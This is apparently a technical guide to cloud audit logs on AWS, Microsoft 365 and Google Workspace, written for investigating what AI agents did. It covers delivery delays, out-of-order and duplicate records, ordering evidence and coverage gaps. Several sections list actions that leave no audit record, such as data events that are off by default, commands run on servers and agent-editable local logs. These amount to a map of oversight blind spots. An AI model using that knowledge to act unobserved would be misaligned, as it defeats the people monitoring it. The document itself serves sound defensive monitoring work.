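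### Waits after connecting a new tool

Customers who start collecting records only after an incident face a further delay. Microsoft says the first content blobs can take up to 12 hours to become available after a customer subscribes to a type of record in the Management Activity API. The wait is longer for Entra, where customers should expect 24 hours before records appear in a new storage account or monitoring tool, and up to three days before they appear in Log Analytics.

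These waits apply to a new connection, not to each record, and the records may already be readable elsewhere. During the 12 hours, an investigator can search the unified audit log in Purview and see recent sign-ins on Entra's pages. It is much better to set up the connections before giving an agent access to anything important.

Delivery can also slow down after a connection is established. Microsoft can notify the customer's server as each new blob becomes available, but if the server repeatedly fails to accept the notifications, Microsoft waits longer and longer between attempts and may eventually stop sending them. The customer can still request a list of available blobs, so a program that also does this regularly will find any blobs it received no notification for.

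### Google Workspace

Google publishes a more detailed list than Microsoft, with a figure for each type of log. It calls the delay "lag time". The same figures apply in the administrator's web console, in Google's alert centre and through its Reports API, so changing between these channels should not make much difference. Google gives the following delays:

- **A couple of minutes:** administrator actions, Drive, Gmail, Chat, Meet, sign-ins, the Gemini AI assistant, and Workspace Studio, in which users can build AI agents.
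- **Tens of minutes:** changes to user accounts. Calendar and Groups also usually take tens of minutes but can take a couple of hours.
- **Hours:** a couple of hours for token events, and up to a few hours for OAuth and Cloud Search.
- **Days:** summary reports. Most take one to three days, reports on accounts and two-step verification up to five, and adoption figures up to six.

OAuth is the standard that lets users authorise an app to act on their account without giving it their password. The app receives a token, which works like a temporary key, and many agents get access to Workspace this way. Drive records arrive within minutes and token records within hours, so an investigator may see an agent reading files well before the log shows who gave it permission. If the token record is missing in the first few hours, that is not evidence that the agent had no authorisation.

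Summary reports are too slow to be much use in an urgent case. A report of files shared outside the organisation takes one to three days, but the individual Drive events behind it should be available within minutes, so the investigator can search and count those instead.

When an export starts in Takeout, Google's tool for exporting a user's data, the audit record arrives almost at once. The record that the export has finished can take many days, depending on the amount of data, though most of this time is probably the export itself rather than a delay in the log. An alert on the start record could give the customer time to stop a large export.

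Google warns that a small number of records may take longer than the listed times, and that in rare cases an event may never be reported. A search over a long period can also take so long that the newest results are out of date by the time it finishes, so Google recommends searching a short period for live monitoring.

Panther, which sells software that collects and analyses security logs, gives an example of a delayed record in *Why do I experience delays in parsing Google Workspace events*. The event time is 22:39 on 5 December 2022, but Panther's software did not process the record until 01:11 the next morning, two and a half hours later. Panther attributes the delay to Google and tells customers that records can take minutes or even days. The sample does not include the event type, so we can't tell whether the delay was unusual; two and a half hours would be normal for an OAuth event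 but very late for a Gmail one. Some of the delay could also have come from Panther's own software.

Google's list covers Workspace but not Google Cloud audit logs. Google Cloud customers can roughly estimate their own delay using the `receiveTimestamp` in each entry.

### Documented delays compared

Other SaaS providers can be less specific. In *Organizations API audit logs delay* (George), a developer building a tool to collect audit logs from Atlassian, the maker of Jira, noted the delay mentioned in Atlassian's documentation and asked for a maximum that would be safe to assume. Without a stated maximum, a developer has to measure the delay or choose a generous margin.

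The table gives the providers' own figures. They are not directly comparable, because AWS gives an average, Microsoft mostly gives typical times, and Google gives approximate times. "None stated" means the provider gives the figure without promising to meet it.

| Service and log | Documented delay | Guaranteed time |
|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail, delivery to S3 | About 5 minutes on average | None; AWS states this explicitly |
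| Microsoft 365 unified audit log, core services | Typically 60 to 90 minutes | None; Microsoft states this explicitly |
| Microsoft 365 unified audit log, other services | May be longer than for core services; up to 24 hours for some in the table withdrawn in 2022 | None; Microsoft states this explicitly |
| Entra sign-in and audit logs | No current percentiles; formerly 95% within 2 minutes and 99% within 5 | None stated |
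| Microsoft Graph activity log | Within 30 minutes in most regions; sometimes up to 2 hours | None stated |
| Azure activity log | Usually 3 to 20 minutes | None stated |
| Azure resource logs | Usually 3 to 10 minutes | None stated |
| Google Workspace: administrator actions, Drive, Gmail, Workspace Studio | A couple of minutes | None; Google warns of longer delays |
| Google Workspace: Calendar, Groups | Tens of minutes, up to a couple of hours | None; Google warns of longer delays |
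| Google Workspace: OAuth and token events | A couple of hours to a few hours | None; Google warns of longer delays |
| Google Workspace: summary reports | 1 to 6 days | None; Google warns of longer delays |

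## Why do records arrive out of order or twice, and can the sequence be recovered?

Cloud providers collect audit records from many machines that send them independently, so a record can easily reach the customer before an earlier one. Some records also arrive twice, because providers resend a record rather than risk losing it. Most duplicates are easy to remove, but the original order is harder to recover. Part of the sequence can usually be established from the records themselves, and the rest can be inferred, with less certainty, from event times. If an agent changes the same resource twice within a second, guessing the order wrong can lead to the opposite conclusion about the state it left the resource in.

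### Separate buffers

According to AWS's FAQ, CloudTrail captures and processes the records of most services in the Region where the action took place before delivering them to the Region of the customer's bucket. If each Region fills its own five-minute buffer, as Cox's model suggests, the buffers close at different times. Suppose an agent creates a server in Ireland at 10:00 and another in Ohio at 10:02. If the Irish call opens a new buffer but Ohio's has been open since 9:58, the Ohio record arrives at about 10:03 and the Irish one at about 10:05.

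An agent that works in only one Region can have the same problem. CloudTrail captures IAM events at IAM's global endpoint, so the record of a permissions change may reach the customer by a different route from the records of calls made just before and after it.

The order inside a file is no more reliable, since AWS says the events in CloudTrail log files appear in no specific order. Each file's name includes its delivery time, but according to AWS's *CloudTrail log file examples*, the file can contain records from any time before that. A file stamped 14:10 could hold a record from 14:06 next to one from early that morning.

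Microsoft 365 has the same problem, since a later content blob can hold older events. Microsoft says it is working to shorten the delay but can't guarantee that events appear in sequence. It lists blobs in the order they became available, but its notifications about new blobs may come in a different order because it resends failed notifications.

### Why sorting by event time is not enough

Sorting records by event time rather than arrival time works well when events are minutes apart, but it is much less reliable when an agent makes several calls a second.

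One difficulty is that timestamps can be too coarse to show the sequence. Microsoft's sample records, like AWS's, give the time only to the whole second, so if an agent makes five calls a second, its records come in groups of five with the same time. Many sorting programs leave such ties in the order they received them, so the output looks properly sorted even though records within each second are only in order of arrival.

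The hosts' clocks may also disagree, and AWS's definition of the event time gives no limit on how far. How far apart must two event times be to prove an order? Some notation:

- d is the difference between the two event times, in whole seconds.
- ε is the largest possible difference between the two clocks, in seconds.

Dropping the fractions of a second can make the gap look almost one second longer than it was, and differences between the clocks can add up to ε more. The true gap is therefore more than d − 1 − ε seconds, and the order is certain only if d is at least 1 + ε. If both times come from the same clock, ε is zero and a difference of one second is enough. If the clocks may differ by a tenth of a second, the event times have to be at least two seconds apart, because d is a whole number. If no value for ε is published, the investigator has to choose a margin and state it.

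A third difficulty, even with a perfect clock, is knowing which moment the event time refers to. AWS records when the request completed, so if an agent sends calls in parallel, a slow call that started first can finish last and be sorted last. The action may also continue after the request completes. In AWS's sample record of a call that starts two servers, both are still "pending" when the request ends, so they were not yet running at the event time. Microsoft names its field `CreationTime`, which doesn't specify whether it means the start or the end of the action.

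### Lamport's "happened before"

Computer scientists met this problem long before cloud computing. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order of events that does not depend on clocks. It applies to a set of processes, each of which does one thing at a time, and which communicate only by sending messages. Event a happened before event b, written a → b, under three rules:

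1. If a and b belong to the same process and a comes first, then a → b.
2. If a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message, then a → b.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither "happened before" the other. One may have occurred a minute earlier, but no chain of messages led from it to the other, so it could not have influenced the other. The result is a partial order, in which only some pairs of events have a definite order.

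If an agent waits for each response before it sends the next request, its calls form a single sequence. However, the services write the audit log, and their records do not normally show whether the agent waited. An agent can also send several requests at once or start a script that makes its own calls, and then it behaves like several processes. An investigator can therefore establish only part of the true order from the audit log alone.

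Lamport also gave a method for putting all events into a single list. Each process keeps a counter, raises it between events and attaches its value to every message it sends. A process that receives a message sets its own counter higher than the attached value. Sorting by counter, with any fixed rule for ties, gives a list consistent with the "happened before" relation. AWS defines no such counter field for CloudTrail records, so customers cannot use this method on them. Even with counters, concurrent events could be listed in either order, so any single timeline of them is partly arbitrary.

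One event can influence another through a channel outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a request on a second computer. The friend's request may get the earlier timestamp because neither computer has information about the call. Two agents could cause the same ordering error by coordinating through a chat service whose messages do not appear in the audit log.

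Good physical clocks can prevent such errors, and Lamport worked out how good they have to be. The condition is

ε / (1 − κ) ≤ μ

where κ is the error in a clock's rate, about one in a million for a typical crystal clock, and μ is the shortest time that a message takes between processes. Since κ is tiny, the clocks must agree to within roughly the time of the fastest message. Lamport treats a clock that ticks as a continuous clock with an error of up to half a tick, so two clocks that tick once a second can differ by a second even if someone has set them perfectly. Messages between machines in one datacenter take milliseconds or less. Whole-second event times therefore miss the condition by a factor of hundreds at least.

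### Evidence that proves an order

Audit records do contain traces of the messages that passed between calls, and an investigator can use these without trusting any clock.

Temporary credentials are the simplest case. Nobody can use one before the provider issues it, so the call that issued it happened before every call that used it. The access key in a CloudTrail record shows which credential the caller used.

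An identifier that one call returns and another uses is equally good evidence of their order, if the service generated it and nobody could have guessed it. CloudTrail records the responses to calls that change something. If one call's response contains the ID of a new encryption key and another call's request includes that ID, the second call must have begun after the first created the key.

Names that the caller chooses are weaker evidence of order than generated IDs. In one of AWS's samples, Mary creates a user named Richard, and the response contains a generated user ID. But the sample request that adds a user to a group gives only a user name, so someone could have deleted one Richard and created another between the two calls. Read-only calls provide even weaker evidence, because CloudTrail leaves their response field empty. If an agent lists the files in a bucket and then deletes one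 of them, the records do not prove that the listing came first.

Some services number the successive changes to a resource. AWS's *S3 Metadata journal tables schema* describes a table of changes to stored files in which every row has a sequence number. Of two rows about the same file, the one with the larger number is more recent. The numbers are long strings that the investigator has to compare as text. The table also contains a request ID, which should let the investigator find the matching CloudTrail record. The investigator needs that record to identify the role an agent used, because the table gives only the account or AWS service behind a request.

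The sequence numbers do not establish an order between different files. AWS's sample table shows three files created within 67 milliseconds, and all three would have the same event time if it were recorded in whole seconds. The table's millisecond times suggest an order but don't prove it, because they are clock readings. The table also omits reads, so it could not show whether an agent read a file before or after someone changed it.

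A record of the state before and after a call can also help, but it doesn't always settle the order. In AWS's sample records, the previous state is "stopped" for a server start and "running" for a server stop. If the log contains one such start and one such stop for the same server, the agent may have stopped a running server and then restarted it, or started a stopped server and then stopped it. The investigator can tell which happened only by knowing the server's state before the first call or after the last.

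*Beyond timestamps* (Dreier, Vanini and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to combine this kind of evidence in computer forensics. Each source of timing information, such as one clock or one series of sequence numbers, is kept separate, and the events within it are put in order. The sources are then linked wherever the evidence shows that one entry preceded another or that both refer to the same moment. This produces a partial order, based on Lamport's idea, from which software can infer further relations.

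The method can also expose a wrong clock. In a teaching case, a suspect claimed to have been watching videos at the time of an attempted homicide. The browser history listed entry 338 at 19:49:05 and entry 378 at 19:47:39. Entry 338 was older by number but more recent by time, so either the numbers or the times were wrong. A changed clock would explain the contradiction.

The same check works on audit logs. If the event time for issuing a credential is three seconds later than that of a call that used it, the two clocks must have differed by more than two seconds. That gives the investigator a lower limit for ε and a reason to distrust other close event times from the same hosts. Dreier and colleagues tested their prototype on evidence from ordinary computers, not cloud logs. One of their sources, the line number in a log file, would be misleading for CloudTrail, where a record's position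 in a file has no meaning.

### Four calls by an agent

The following example is invented. An agent takes on a role, creates an encryption key in KMS, AWS's service for managing such keys, and sets the key's access policy twice. Each policy replaces the whole of the previous one. The records arrive in this order:

| Arrival | Call | Event time | Relevant contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | D: set key policy | 10:00:09 | Key 7f3a; only the company's own account may decrypt |
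| 2nd | B: create key | 10:00:07 | Made with credential T1; returned key ID 7f3a |
| 3rd | C: set key policy | 10:00:09 | Key 7f3a; an outside account may also decrypt |
| 4th | A: take on role | 10:00:06 | Issued credential T1 |

The investigator can prove most of the order:

- A → B, because B used the credential that A issued. The event times alone would not be enough, since they are only one second apart and come from different services.
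- B → C and B → D, because both policy changes name the key ID that B returned.
- A → C and A → D, by Lamport's third rule.

The records don't show whether C or D came first, because both have the same event time and neither contains anything the other produced. Of the 24 possible orders of the four calls, the evidence rules out all but two: A, B, C, D and A, B, D, C. In the first, the agent gave the outside account access and then removed it, so the key ends up restricted to the company. In the second, the agent granted access last, so the outside account can still decrypt the company's data.

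A program that sorts by event time and leaves ties in arrival order would produce A, B, D, C and report that the outside account has access. If the agent had made a mistake and corrected it at once, the report would be a false alarm. If C and D had arrived in the opposite order, the same program could miss a real exposure. Breaking ties by event ID would not help, because those IDs do not indicate order.

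The outcomes don't reveal the order of these calls, because replacing a policy succeeds in either order. They can help with other operations, such as removing a permission. If that call fails when the permission is absent, a successful removal shows that someone had already granted it.

The best way to settle the question is to check the key's current policy. In the example, if that policy allows only the company's account, and nobody has changed it since, D came last. The session transcript may also show the order, if the agent waited for each reply. AWS recommends a similar check for files stored in S3. When two writes to the same file overlap, S3 keeps the one with the latest timestamp, but nobody can predict the order in which the requests reach it, according to AWS's *What is Amazon S3?* AWS therefore recommends reading the file after both writes have been acknowledged.

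Later records can also help. If the outside account successfully decrypts something with the key an hour later, and nothing else could have given it access, C must have come last. AWS Config, which keeps a history of resource settings, may also show the final policy, but AWS warns that Config may create only one entry for several changes in quick succession. That entry would show the end state but not that the outside account briefly had access.

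The order of calls does not always show when a change took effect. Changes to an S3 bucket's settings take time to propagate, and AWS recommends waiting 15 minutes after first turning on versioning before writing or deleting files. If an agent tightens a setting and reads a file a second later, the old setting may still apply to the read.

### Why the same record arrives twice

Under at-least-once delivery, a sender that gets no confirmation sends the record again, even though the first copy may have arrived. This suits audit records, since a customer can remove a duplicate but cannot recreate a missing record.

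According to AWS's FAQ, duplicate CloudTrail events are uncommon and share the same `eventID`, so the basic rule is to keep one record for each event ID. This handles ordinary redelivery well, but several other situations need more care.

An AWS Region can have up to five CloudTrail trails, and each delivers its own copy of the events it covers. If an organisation's central trail and an account's own trail feed the same database, every event they share appears there twice. Permission changes can appear even more often, because every trail that includes global services receives them. AWS suggests that customers with several single-Region trails include these services in only one. Since CloudTrail generates the ID for the event, the copies should share it, and the basic rule should remove the duplicates.

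Copies of the same event may still differ in content. CloudTrail Lake can add details about the request that trails never include, and it can keep long fields that CloudTrail would otherwise cut short. Keeping the fullest copy is therefore better than keeping the first to arrive.

**Several accounts.** The basic rule keeps both records of an action that involves two accounts, such as Bob's use of Alice's encryption key. To count such an action once, the customer has to group the records by `sharedEventID`, which is present only when CloudTrail delivers an event to more than one account. But Insights events use the same field to link the start and end of a period of unusual activity, so keeping only one record per shared ID would discard the start or end record.

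A CloudTrail correction has its own event ID, and its `originalEventID` field contains the ID of the event it corrects. A program that checks only event IDs would count the action twice and might keep using the incorrect version.

Audit records with the same ID can differ in content. Microsoft's documentation describes the ID of an audit record as unique, but Stephen_Tyrrell (2022), in *Search-UnifiedAuditLog returns records with duplicate ID fields*, found records that shared one. The user's script downloaded an hour of records at a time, at least 24 hours after the events. In most cases, the records that shared an ID had identical contents. But in the published example, two records of a failed sign-in had the same ID and the same timestamp, to the second, and differed in one value, which was `SAS:BeginAuth` in one and `SAS:EndAuth` in the other.

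The names suggest the beginning and end of one authentication step, so these were probably two real events. Removing duplicates by ID would have deleted one of them. The post does not say how often such pairs occurred, and nobody from Microsoft replied to it. Still, one documented case is reason enough to compare the contents of Microsoft records that share an ID before deleting any.

**Faults at the provider.** Petri's *Duplicate logs in Microsoft 365 Audit Log Search* reproduces a Microsoft notice saying that a configuration problem had duplicated audit events from 28 and 29 July 2021. The duplicates appeared in both searches and the Management Activity API. The copy of the notice in Handsontek's *Duplicate logs in Microsoft 365 Audit* lists the affected services as Exchange, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive. Microsoft told customers they did not need to do anything.

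The notice does not state how many duplicates there were or whether they had the same IDs as the originals. If they had new IDs, a customer could find them only by comparing the records' other fields. That is risky for an agent's records, because an agent that repeats a request within a second may produce two genuine records that look just like duplicates.

A fault can also duplicate some records and lose others. In a notice about Azure's Log Analytics, Huilgol (2021) reported that an upstream component had sent duplicate data for about five hours on 3 October. Up to a quarter of customers in West Europe may have seen duplicated audit logs "as well as some data loss". During such a fault, the record count could look normal even though some records were missing.

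**Searching and downloading.** Some duplicates arise only when the customer retrieves the records. *Searching Audit log Strange Behavior* (swhitestrath, 2021) describes a script that worked for about two months, then began returning thousands of duplicate records. Each had a result index of −1, whereas a normal search numbers its results from 1. Stephen_Tyrrell's script treats a negative index as an error and reruns the search, which is safer than trying to clean up the results.

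Collectors can also download the same batch twice. Microsoft may send several notifications for one blob, and security companies such as Secureworks search overlapping periods to catch late records. If a collector saves a blob's records but crashes before marking the blob as finished, it will download the blob again after restarting. Marking the blob as finished first would avoid these duplicates, but a crash before the records were saved would then lose them.

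A request for blobs through Microsoft's interface includes the start of the chosen period but excludes the end, so a program can ask for 10:00 to 11:00 and then 11:00 to 12:00 without receiving a blob from exactly 11:00 twice. Each blob also has its own ID, which the program can check before downloading it.

### Effects on counts and replay

Duplicate records inflate counts. If an agent deletes 40 files and a collector downloads a quarter of the records twice, the log appears to show 50 deletions, and an alert set to go off at 45 deletions would be a false alarm. Two tools can also give different counts for the same data. Microsoft acknowledged in *Total count includes duplicate results* (2026) that the total in Activity Explorer, a page in its Purview portal, could be higher than the number of exported records, because only the export removed duplicates. Microsoft decided to relabel the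 total "Total results loaded".

Replay means applying the recorded changes one after another to work out the state of a resource. A duplicate often does no harm here, since setting the same policy twice in a row has the same result as setting it once. But a copy that arrives after a different change can produce the wrong state. Suppose the true order in the example was C and then D, and a second copy of C arrives a few minutes later. A program that applies records as they arrive would apply C, then D, then C again, and wrongly show that the outside account has access. Duplicates also cause errors when an operation adds something. A program that replays the creation of two servers twice may count four.

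A careful investigator can avoid most of these errors with the following procedure:

1. Keep the original files and blobs unchanged, and note the source and arrival time of each.
2. Skip any file or blob that the program has already processed, but mark it as processed only after saving its records.
3. Merge records that have the same ID and the same contents. If the contents differ, keep every version. For CloudTrail, treat them as versions of one event; for Microsoft, allow for the possibility that they are separate events.
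4. Link related records instead of deleting them. Use `sharedEventID` for copies in different accounts and `originalEventID` for corrections. If two records match in everything except their IDs, mark them as possible duplicates and give the count both with and without them.
5. Establish the order that credentials, returned identifiers and sequence numbers prove. Then add pairs whose event times are further apart than the chosen margin, remembering that for AWS these times show when requests finished.
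6. Look for contradictions, such as a credential that seems to have been used before its issue. Correct or discard the event times responsible.
7. For each pair still without an order, replay both possibilities. If they lead to the same final state, the order may not matter. If they don't, check the resource itself, and report both possibilities if that does not settle the question.
8. Repeat the procedure as late records arrive, at least until the watermark, the estimate of how far the log is complete, has passed the end of the session.

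## Which actions are never recorded?

An action can go unrecorded because the customer has not turned on logging for it, the provider does not log it, or the customer's licence does not include that kind of record. Some actions, such as commands typed on a server, are not requests to the cloud provider, so its audit log does not cover them. Other actions leave a record without the detail an investigator needs. Customers can close many of these gaps, but only in advance, because turning on logging does not create records of past actions.

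### Logging that is off by default

On AWS, the gap that matters most for agents is probably data events, which are off by default and cost extra. The category covers much more than reading stored files. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, an agent would produce data events by:

- deleting a file from an S3 bucket or an item from a DynamoDB table
- running a Lambda function, a short program that AWS runs on request
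- sending a message through SNS, AWS's notification service
- reading the contents of a disk snapshot, block by block
- using the code interpreter or web browser that AWS hosts for agents

A default trail would record none of these. AWS explains in a support article that they don't appear in Event history either, so an empty search there is not evidence that an agent left the files alone.

A customer who turns on data events may log only some of them. Each trail has selectors, which are rules for which events to log. Basic selectors can cover S3 files, Lambda functions and DynamoDB tables, but every other type of data event needs an advanced selector. Customers can also filter by operation name to save money. A trail that logs only deletions, for example, will have no record of the files an agent read.

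CloudTrail's network activity events are also off by default and cost extra. They record calls that pass through a VPC endpoint, a private connection between a customer's network and an AWS service. The customer has to turn them on separately for each service, and AWS's *Logging network activity events* lists the supported services.

Most calls through an endpoint already produce an ordinary record, but that record goes to the account that made the call and the account that owns the resource. If an agent inside a company's network uses an outside account's credentials to write to that account's storage, the company's ordinary trails receive nothing, because the company owns neither the account nor the storage. The company would receive a network activity event because it owns the endpoint. According to AWS, before it introduced these events, endpoint owners had no way to record calls that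 their own endpoint policy had refused.

Google's Data Access logs are usually off too, so an agent that reads files in Cloud Storage normally leaves no record. Calls through Google Cloud's MCP servers have a separate logging setting, so a customer who turns on logging only for storage could still miss them. Access to public resources goes unrecorded whatever the settings. If an agent makes a private bucket public by mistake, the Admin Activity log will show the change, but the audit logs won't show who downloaded the files afterwards.

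Microsoft logs conversations with its own Copilot assistants automatically if auditing is on. It does not log AI applications from other companies until the customer accepts separate pay-as-you-go billing. An organisation that uses several AI assistants may therefore have records for only one of them.

### Services and calls that the provider does not log

CloudTrail covers "most" AWS services, according to AWS's FAQ. AWS's *CloudTrail supported services and integrations* excludes services still in preview, services without a public API, and AWS Import/Export. However, AWS's list of supported services includes a few previews, so an agent's actions in a preview service might or might not be recorded. "Unsupported" seems to mean that AWS makes no commitment, so the customer has to test the service to find out.

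Support for a service does not always include its data events. CloudTrail has supported management events for AWS's Simple Workflow Service, which coordinates the steps of a program, since May 2014, but data events only since February 2024. For almost ten years, no setting would have recorded those data events. For S3, the gap was about 14 months. Investigators of an old incident need to check what the provider supported at the time, because the current list may include events that could not be recorded then.

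Google Cloud's coverage is incomplete too. Google says all its cloud services "will eventually provide audit logs", which implies that some do not yet.

Microsoft (2025) announced that its unified audit log would begin to record what administrators do to Copilot agents. Records of blocking, deploying and removing an agent began in October 2025, and records of publishing, rejecting and deleting one began in November. If an administrator, or an agent with an administrator's permissions, removed a Copilot agent in August 2025, a search for this type of record would find nothing.

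Some gaps depend on where the data is stored. Microsoft does not support auditing for public folder mailboxes, which hold mail shared across an organisation. It also does not support mailbox auditing across geographic locations. If a multinational company gives an agent in one location access to a shared mailbox in another, the mailbox's audit log will not include the agent's actions.

### Records that depend on the licence

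Microsoft's `MailItemsAccessed` event records access to messages in a mailbox. It is one of the most useful records after a break-in, because intruders often read email to choose their next target. But for several years, Microsoft produced it only for customers with a more expensive licence.

Practical 365's *Purview Audit Standard Searches Still Malfunctioning* gives the early history. Microsoft announced the event in January 2019, ran into software bugs in April and resumed the work in June. In October 2019 it decided to require a new licence. In July 2023, under pressure from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Microsoft agreed to give customers with standard licences wider access to security logs at no extra cost.

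The change took about a year. Office 365 for IT Pros (2023), a site for Microsoft 365 administrators, tried and failed that September to turn on the event for a mailbox with an E3 licence, a common business plan that includes only standard auditing. Tony Redmond, writing for Practical 365, called the delay unacceptable, arguing that Exchange already checked for one licence before producing the event and could easily check for two.

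*Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit*, by Microsoft employee arishojaswi (2024), lists `MailItemsAccessed` among 19 events newly available with standard licences. Microsoft released a preview in May 2024 and planned to complete the general release by mid-September.

The `MailItemsAccessed` event is now part of standard auditing, and Microsoft turns it on by default for users with E3 and E5 licences. The change was not retroactive, so if someone read an E3 mailbox in 2022, the customer will never have a `MailItemsAccessed` record of it.

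The event may be off even on a mailbox with the right licence. Microsoft did not add it to mailboxes whose audit settings an administrator had customised (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Microsoft Finally Delivers Promised Audit Events to Purview Audit Standard Tenants*, 2024). An administrator has to add it to those mailboxes by hand or restore their default settings. As a result, a company that customised its settings years ago to record more could now be recording less than one that kept the defaults.

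Checking the settings is not enough to confirm that Microsoft is recording access to a mailbox. In 2024 Microsoft told administrators to set the `AuditEnabled` property to true for every user with a standard licence, whatever its current value. But Microsoft's current guidance says that default auditing ignores this property, and that the usual command for checking it always displays "True", even when the real value is false.

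Several mailbox actions are not logged by default on any licence, including opening an attachment, moving a message to another folder and searching the mailbox. Microsoft describes the search event as covering searches in Outlook and the Windows Mail app, so an agent that searches through an API may not produce it even when logging for it is turned on. Group mailboxes have a fixed list of logged actions that does not include `MailItemsAccessed`, so if an agent reads a team's shared group mail, the log may contain only what the agent sent, changed or deleted. Administrators can also exempt a user from mailbox auditing, so it is worth checking that an agent's account is not exempt.

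Exchange may also limit how many of these events it records. An older version of Microsoft's *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts* warned that if a mailbox produced more than 1,000 MailItemsAccessed records in under 24 hours, Exchange would stop producing them for the next 24 hours. The current version doesn't mention this limit, but *What Did the Attacker Read?* (2025), by the security company NVISO, still described it. Microsoft may have removed the limit or only the passage about it.

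A single agent probably would not reach the limit. Exchange combines individual messages opened within two minutes into one record, so an agent working without a break should produce at most 24 × 60 / 2 = 720 records a day. The mailbox's owner and other programs could produce the remaining records needed to reach the limit. Until Microsoft clarifies the matter, an investigator who finds about 1,000 records followed by a day with none should assume that Exchange stopped logging, as NVISO advises.

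### Actions that are not cloud API calls

CloudTrail mostly records API calls to AWS, such as the call that creates a database server. It normally doesn't record the statements a program runs inside the database, because those go straight to the database over a separate connection. An agent could therefore delete every row in a customer table without making an AWS API call.

The same is true of servers. Suppose an agent does the following:

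1. It creates a server, which CloudTrail records as a management event.
2. It logs in to the server and deletes a folder. CloudTrail has no record of the command.
3. It runs a script on the server that changes a storage bucket's permissions. This is an AWS call again, so CloudTrail records it.

The log would contain the first and third steps with nothing between them, so an investigator could easily conclude that the agent had done nothing on the server itself.

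There are partial exceptions. Some AWS databases accept statements through the RDS Data API, and CloudTrail can log those calls as data events if the customer turns on that logging. CloudTrail can also log API activity on an EC2 Instance Connect endpoint, which people and programs can use to reach a server. Those logs may show that an agent connected, but not which commands it typed.

A provider also can't record what happens to a copy outside its service. Once a mail program has downloaded a mailbox from Microsoft's servers, its user can read the messages offline. Microsoft advises investigators to assume that an intruder who synchronised a mailbox has all of it. If an agent downloads a spreadsheet, the log may show one download whether the agent then reads one row or all of them.

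To cover these actions, the customer needs other logs, such as the database's audit log and the server's operating system log. The agent's session transcript may also help. However, a server's log is often stored on the server itself, where an agent with administrator permissions could change or delete it. The log is much better evidence if the server sends a copy of each entry elsewhere as soon as it writes the entry.

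### Records without the needed detail

An incomplete record may be no more useful to an investigator than a missing one, although it is not strictly a coverage gap. One cause is size limits. According to AWS, CloudTrail omits request parameters larger than 100 KB from events in a trail, which can happen with a very large batch of changes. The same limit applies to the response, and CloudTrail truncates error messages at 1 KB.

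One call can also affect many resources. According to AWS's *Document history*, AWS began listing the individual files in its records of bulk S3 deletions only in June 2025. Customers can leave this list out. Without it, an agent's deletion of 500 files in one call may appear as a single event that does not identify them all.

CloudTrail can also summarise data events for customers who find the full volume too expensive to process. Each aggregated event covers five minutes and gives totals and the main users, operations and resources behind them. AWS suggests that customers send these summaries to their security tools in place of the individual data events. If an agent read 400 files in five minutes, a tool that receives only the summaries might show the total and some of the files, but not the order in which the agent read them. The trail's bucket is a better place to investigate, because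 a customer has to log data events before CloudTrail can summarise them, so the individual records should still be there.

Microsoft reduces the detail of email records in three ways:

- **Grouping:** when Exchange combines the messages opened within two minutes, the record still identifies each message, but the exact order may be unclear.
- **Synchronisation:** when a desktop version of Outlook downloads a folder, the record identifies the folder and not the messages.
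- **Repeats:** Exchange drops repeated records of access to the same message within an hour, unless something such as the session or IP address has changed.

An agent that opens one message 20 times in an hour may leave only one record. That record shows that the agent had access to the message, but not how many times a faulty agent repeated the action.

Some records omit who made the request. When Google Cloud refuses a read-only request because the caller lacks permission, it may remove the caller's email address from the record, unless the caller is a service account (an account meant for programs). An agent with its own service account would remain identifiable. If it used an employee's account, an investigator might see that someone had tried to read the data but not who.

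A Microsoft 365 Copilot audit record should list the files, emails and other resources that Copilot used for its answer. Until Microsoft corrected the fault in August 2025, some records omitted the file Copilot had used, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*. The record identifies the user's prompt and Copilot's reply by number but does not include their text, so an investigator who wants to know why Copilot opened a file needs to find the conversation elsewhere.

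### When documented events are missing

All the gaps described so far follow from the providers' own documentation. Researchers have also found cloud calls that left no record, and providers have fixed some of these faults. In one case, the monitoring company Datadog checked whether Microsoft was recording the events it had promised to record (*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, 2026).

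Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. Microsoft lists the administrative actions that should appear in the unified audit log and states that this logging is on by default for every customer. In August 2025, Datadog created a new agent and performed several of the listed actions on it. After 30 minutes, the log contained only two types of record related to Copilot Studio, one for creating the agent and one for a general API call. Datadog waited 24 hours in case the others were late, but no more arrived.

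Datadog then compared its actions with Microsoft's list. Four types of event were absent:

- changing how the agent authenticates its users
- changing its settings for App Insights, a monitoring service that can record the agent's conversations
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version of the agent

Datadog reported the problem on 2 September, and Microsoft reproduced it within two weeks. Microsoft had fixed the logging by 5 October, and Datadog confirmed that all four events were appearing. But when Datadog repeated the test in November, the authentication and App Insights events were missing again. Later tests produced them occasionally or not at all, even though Datadog followed the same steps each time. In December Microsoft said that another fix was coming, but in March 2026 it said that its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

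Microsoft reproduced the original fault, so it is well established. The later one is less certain because Datadog did not publish how many times it repeated each action or how many records appeared, so it is hard to tell how often the logging failed. Both companies' results could be correct if the fault affected only some customers or some periods.

The 24-hour wait matches the longest delay in Microsoft's withdrawn table for related services such as Power Apps, but Microsoft now gives no upper limit, so events could have arrived later. In the original test, however, Datadog confirmed that the gaps remained after several days, which makes a delay an unlikely explanation.

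Datadog initially reported a fifth missing event. Microsoft replied that this one was working as intended and changed its documentation. A mismatch between the list of documented events and the log can therefore be an error in the list.

A few events may go unrecorded even where logging is on and works as designed. Google warns that in rare cases Workspace events "might not be reported". It does not say how rare these cases are or which events they affect, so customers can't assume that any type of Workspace event is always recorded.

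### How to test coverage

Customers can test their own coverage much as Datadog did. It is best to do this before an agent starts work, using test resources and a separate account with the same licence and permissions the agent will have.

1. List the actions the agent's permissions allow, including reads, searches and deletions. For each one, note whether the provider's documentation promises a record.
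2. Check the settings. On AWS, the command `get-event-selectors` shows what a trail logs. Correct any obvious omissions first.
3. Perform each action several times and write down the exact time. Give each test resource a unique name so that its records are easy to find. Use the same route as the agent, because an action through an API may not leave the same record as one in a web page.
4. Include a few actions that are known to leave records. If these are missing too, the likely cause is a delay or a fault in collection, and the test has to wait.
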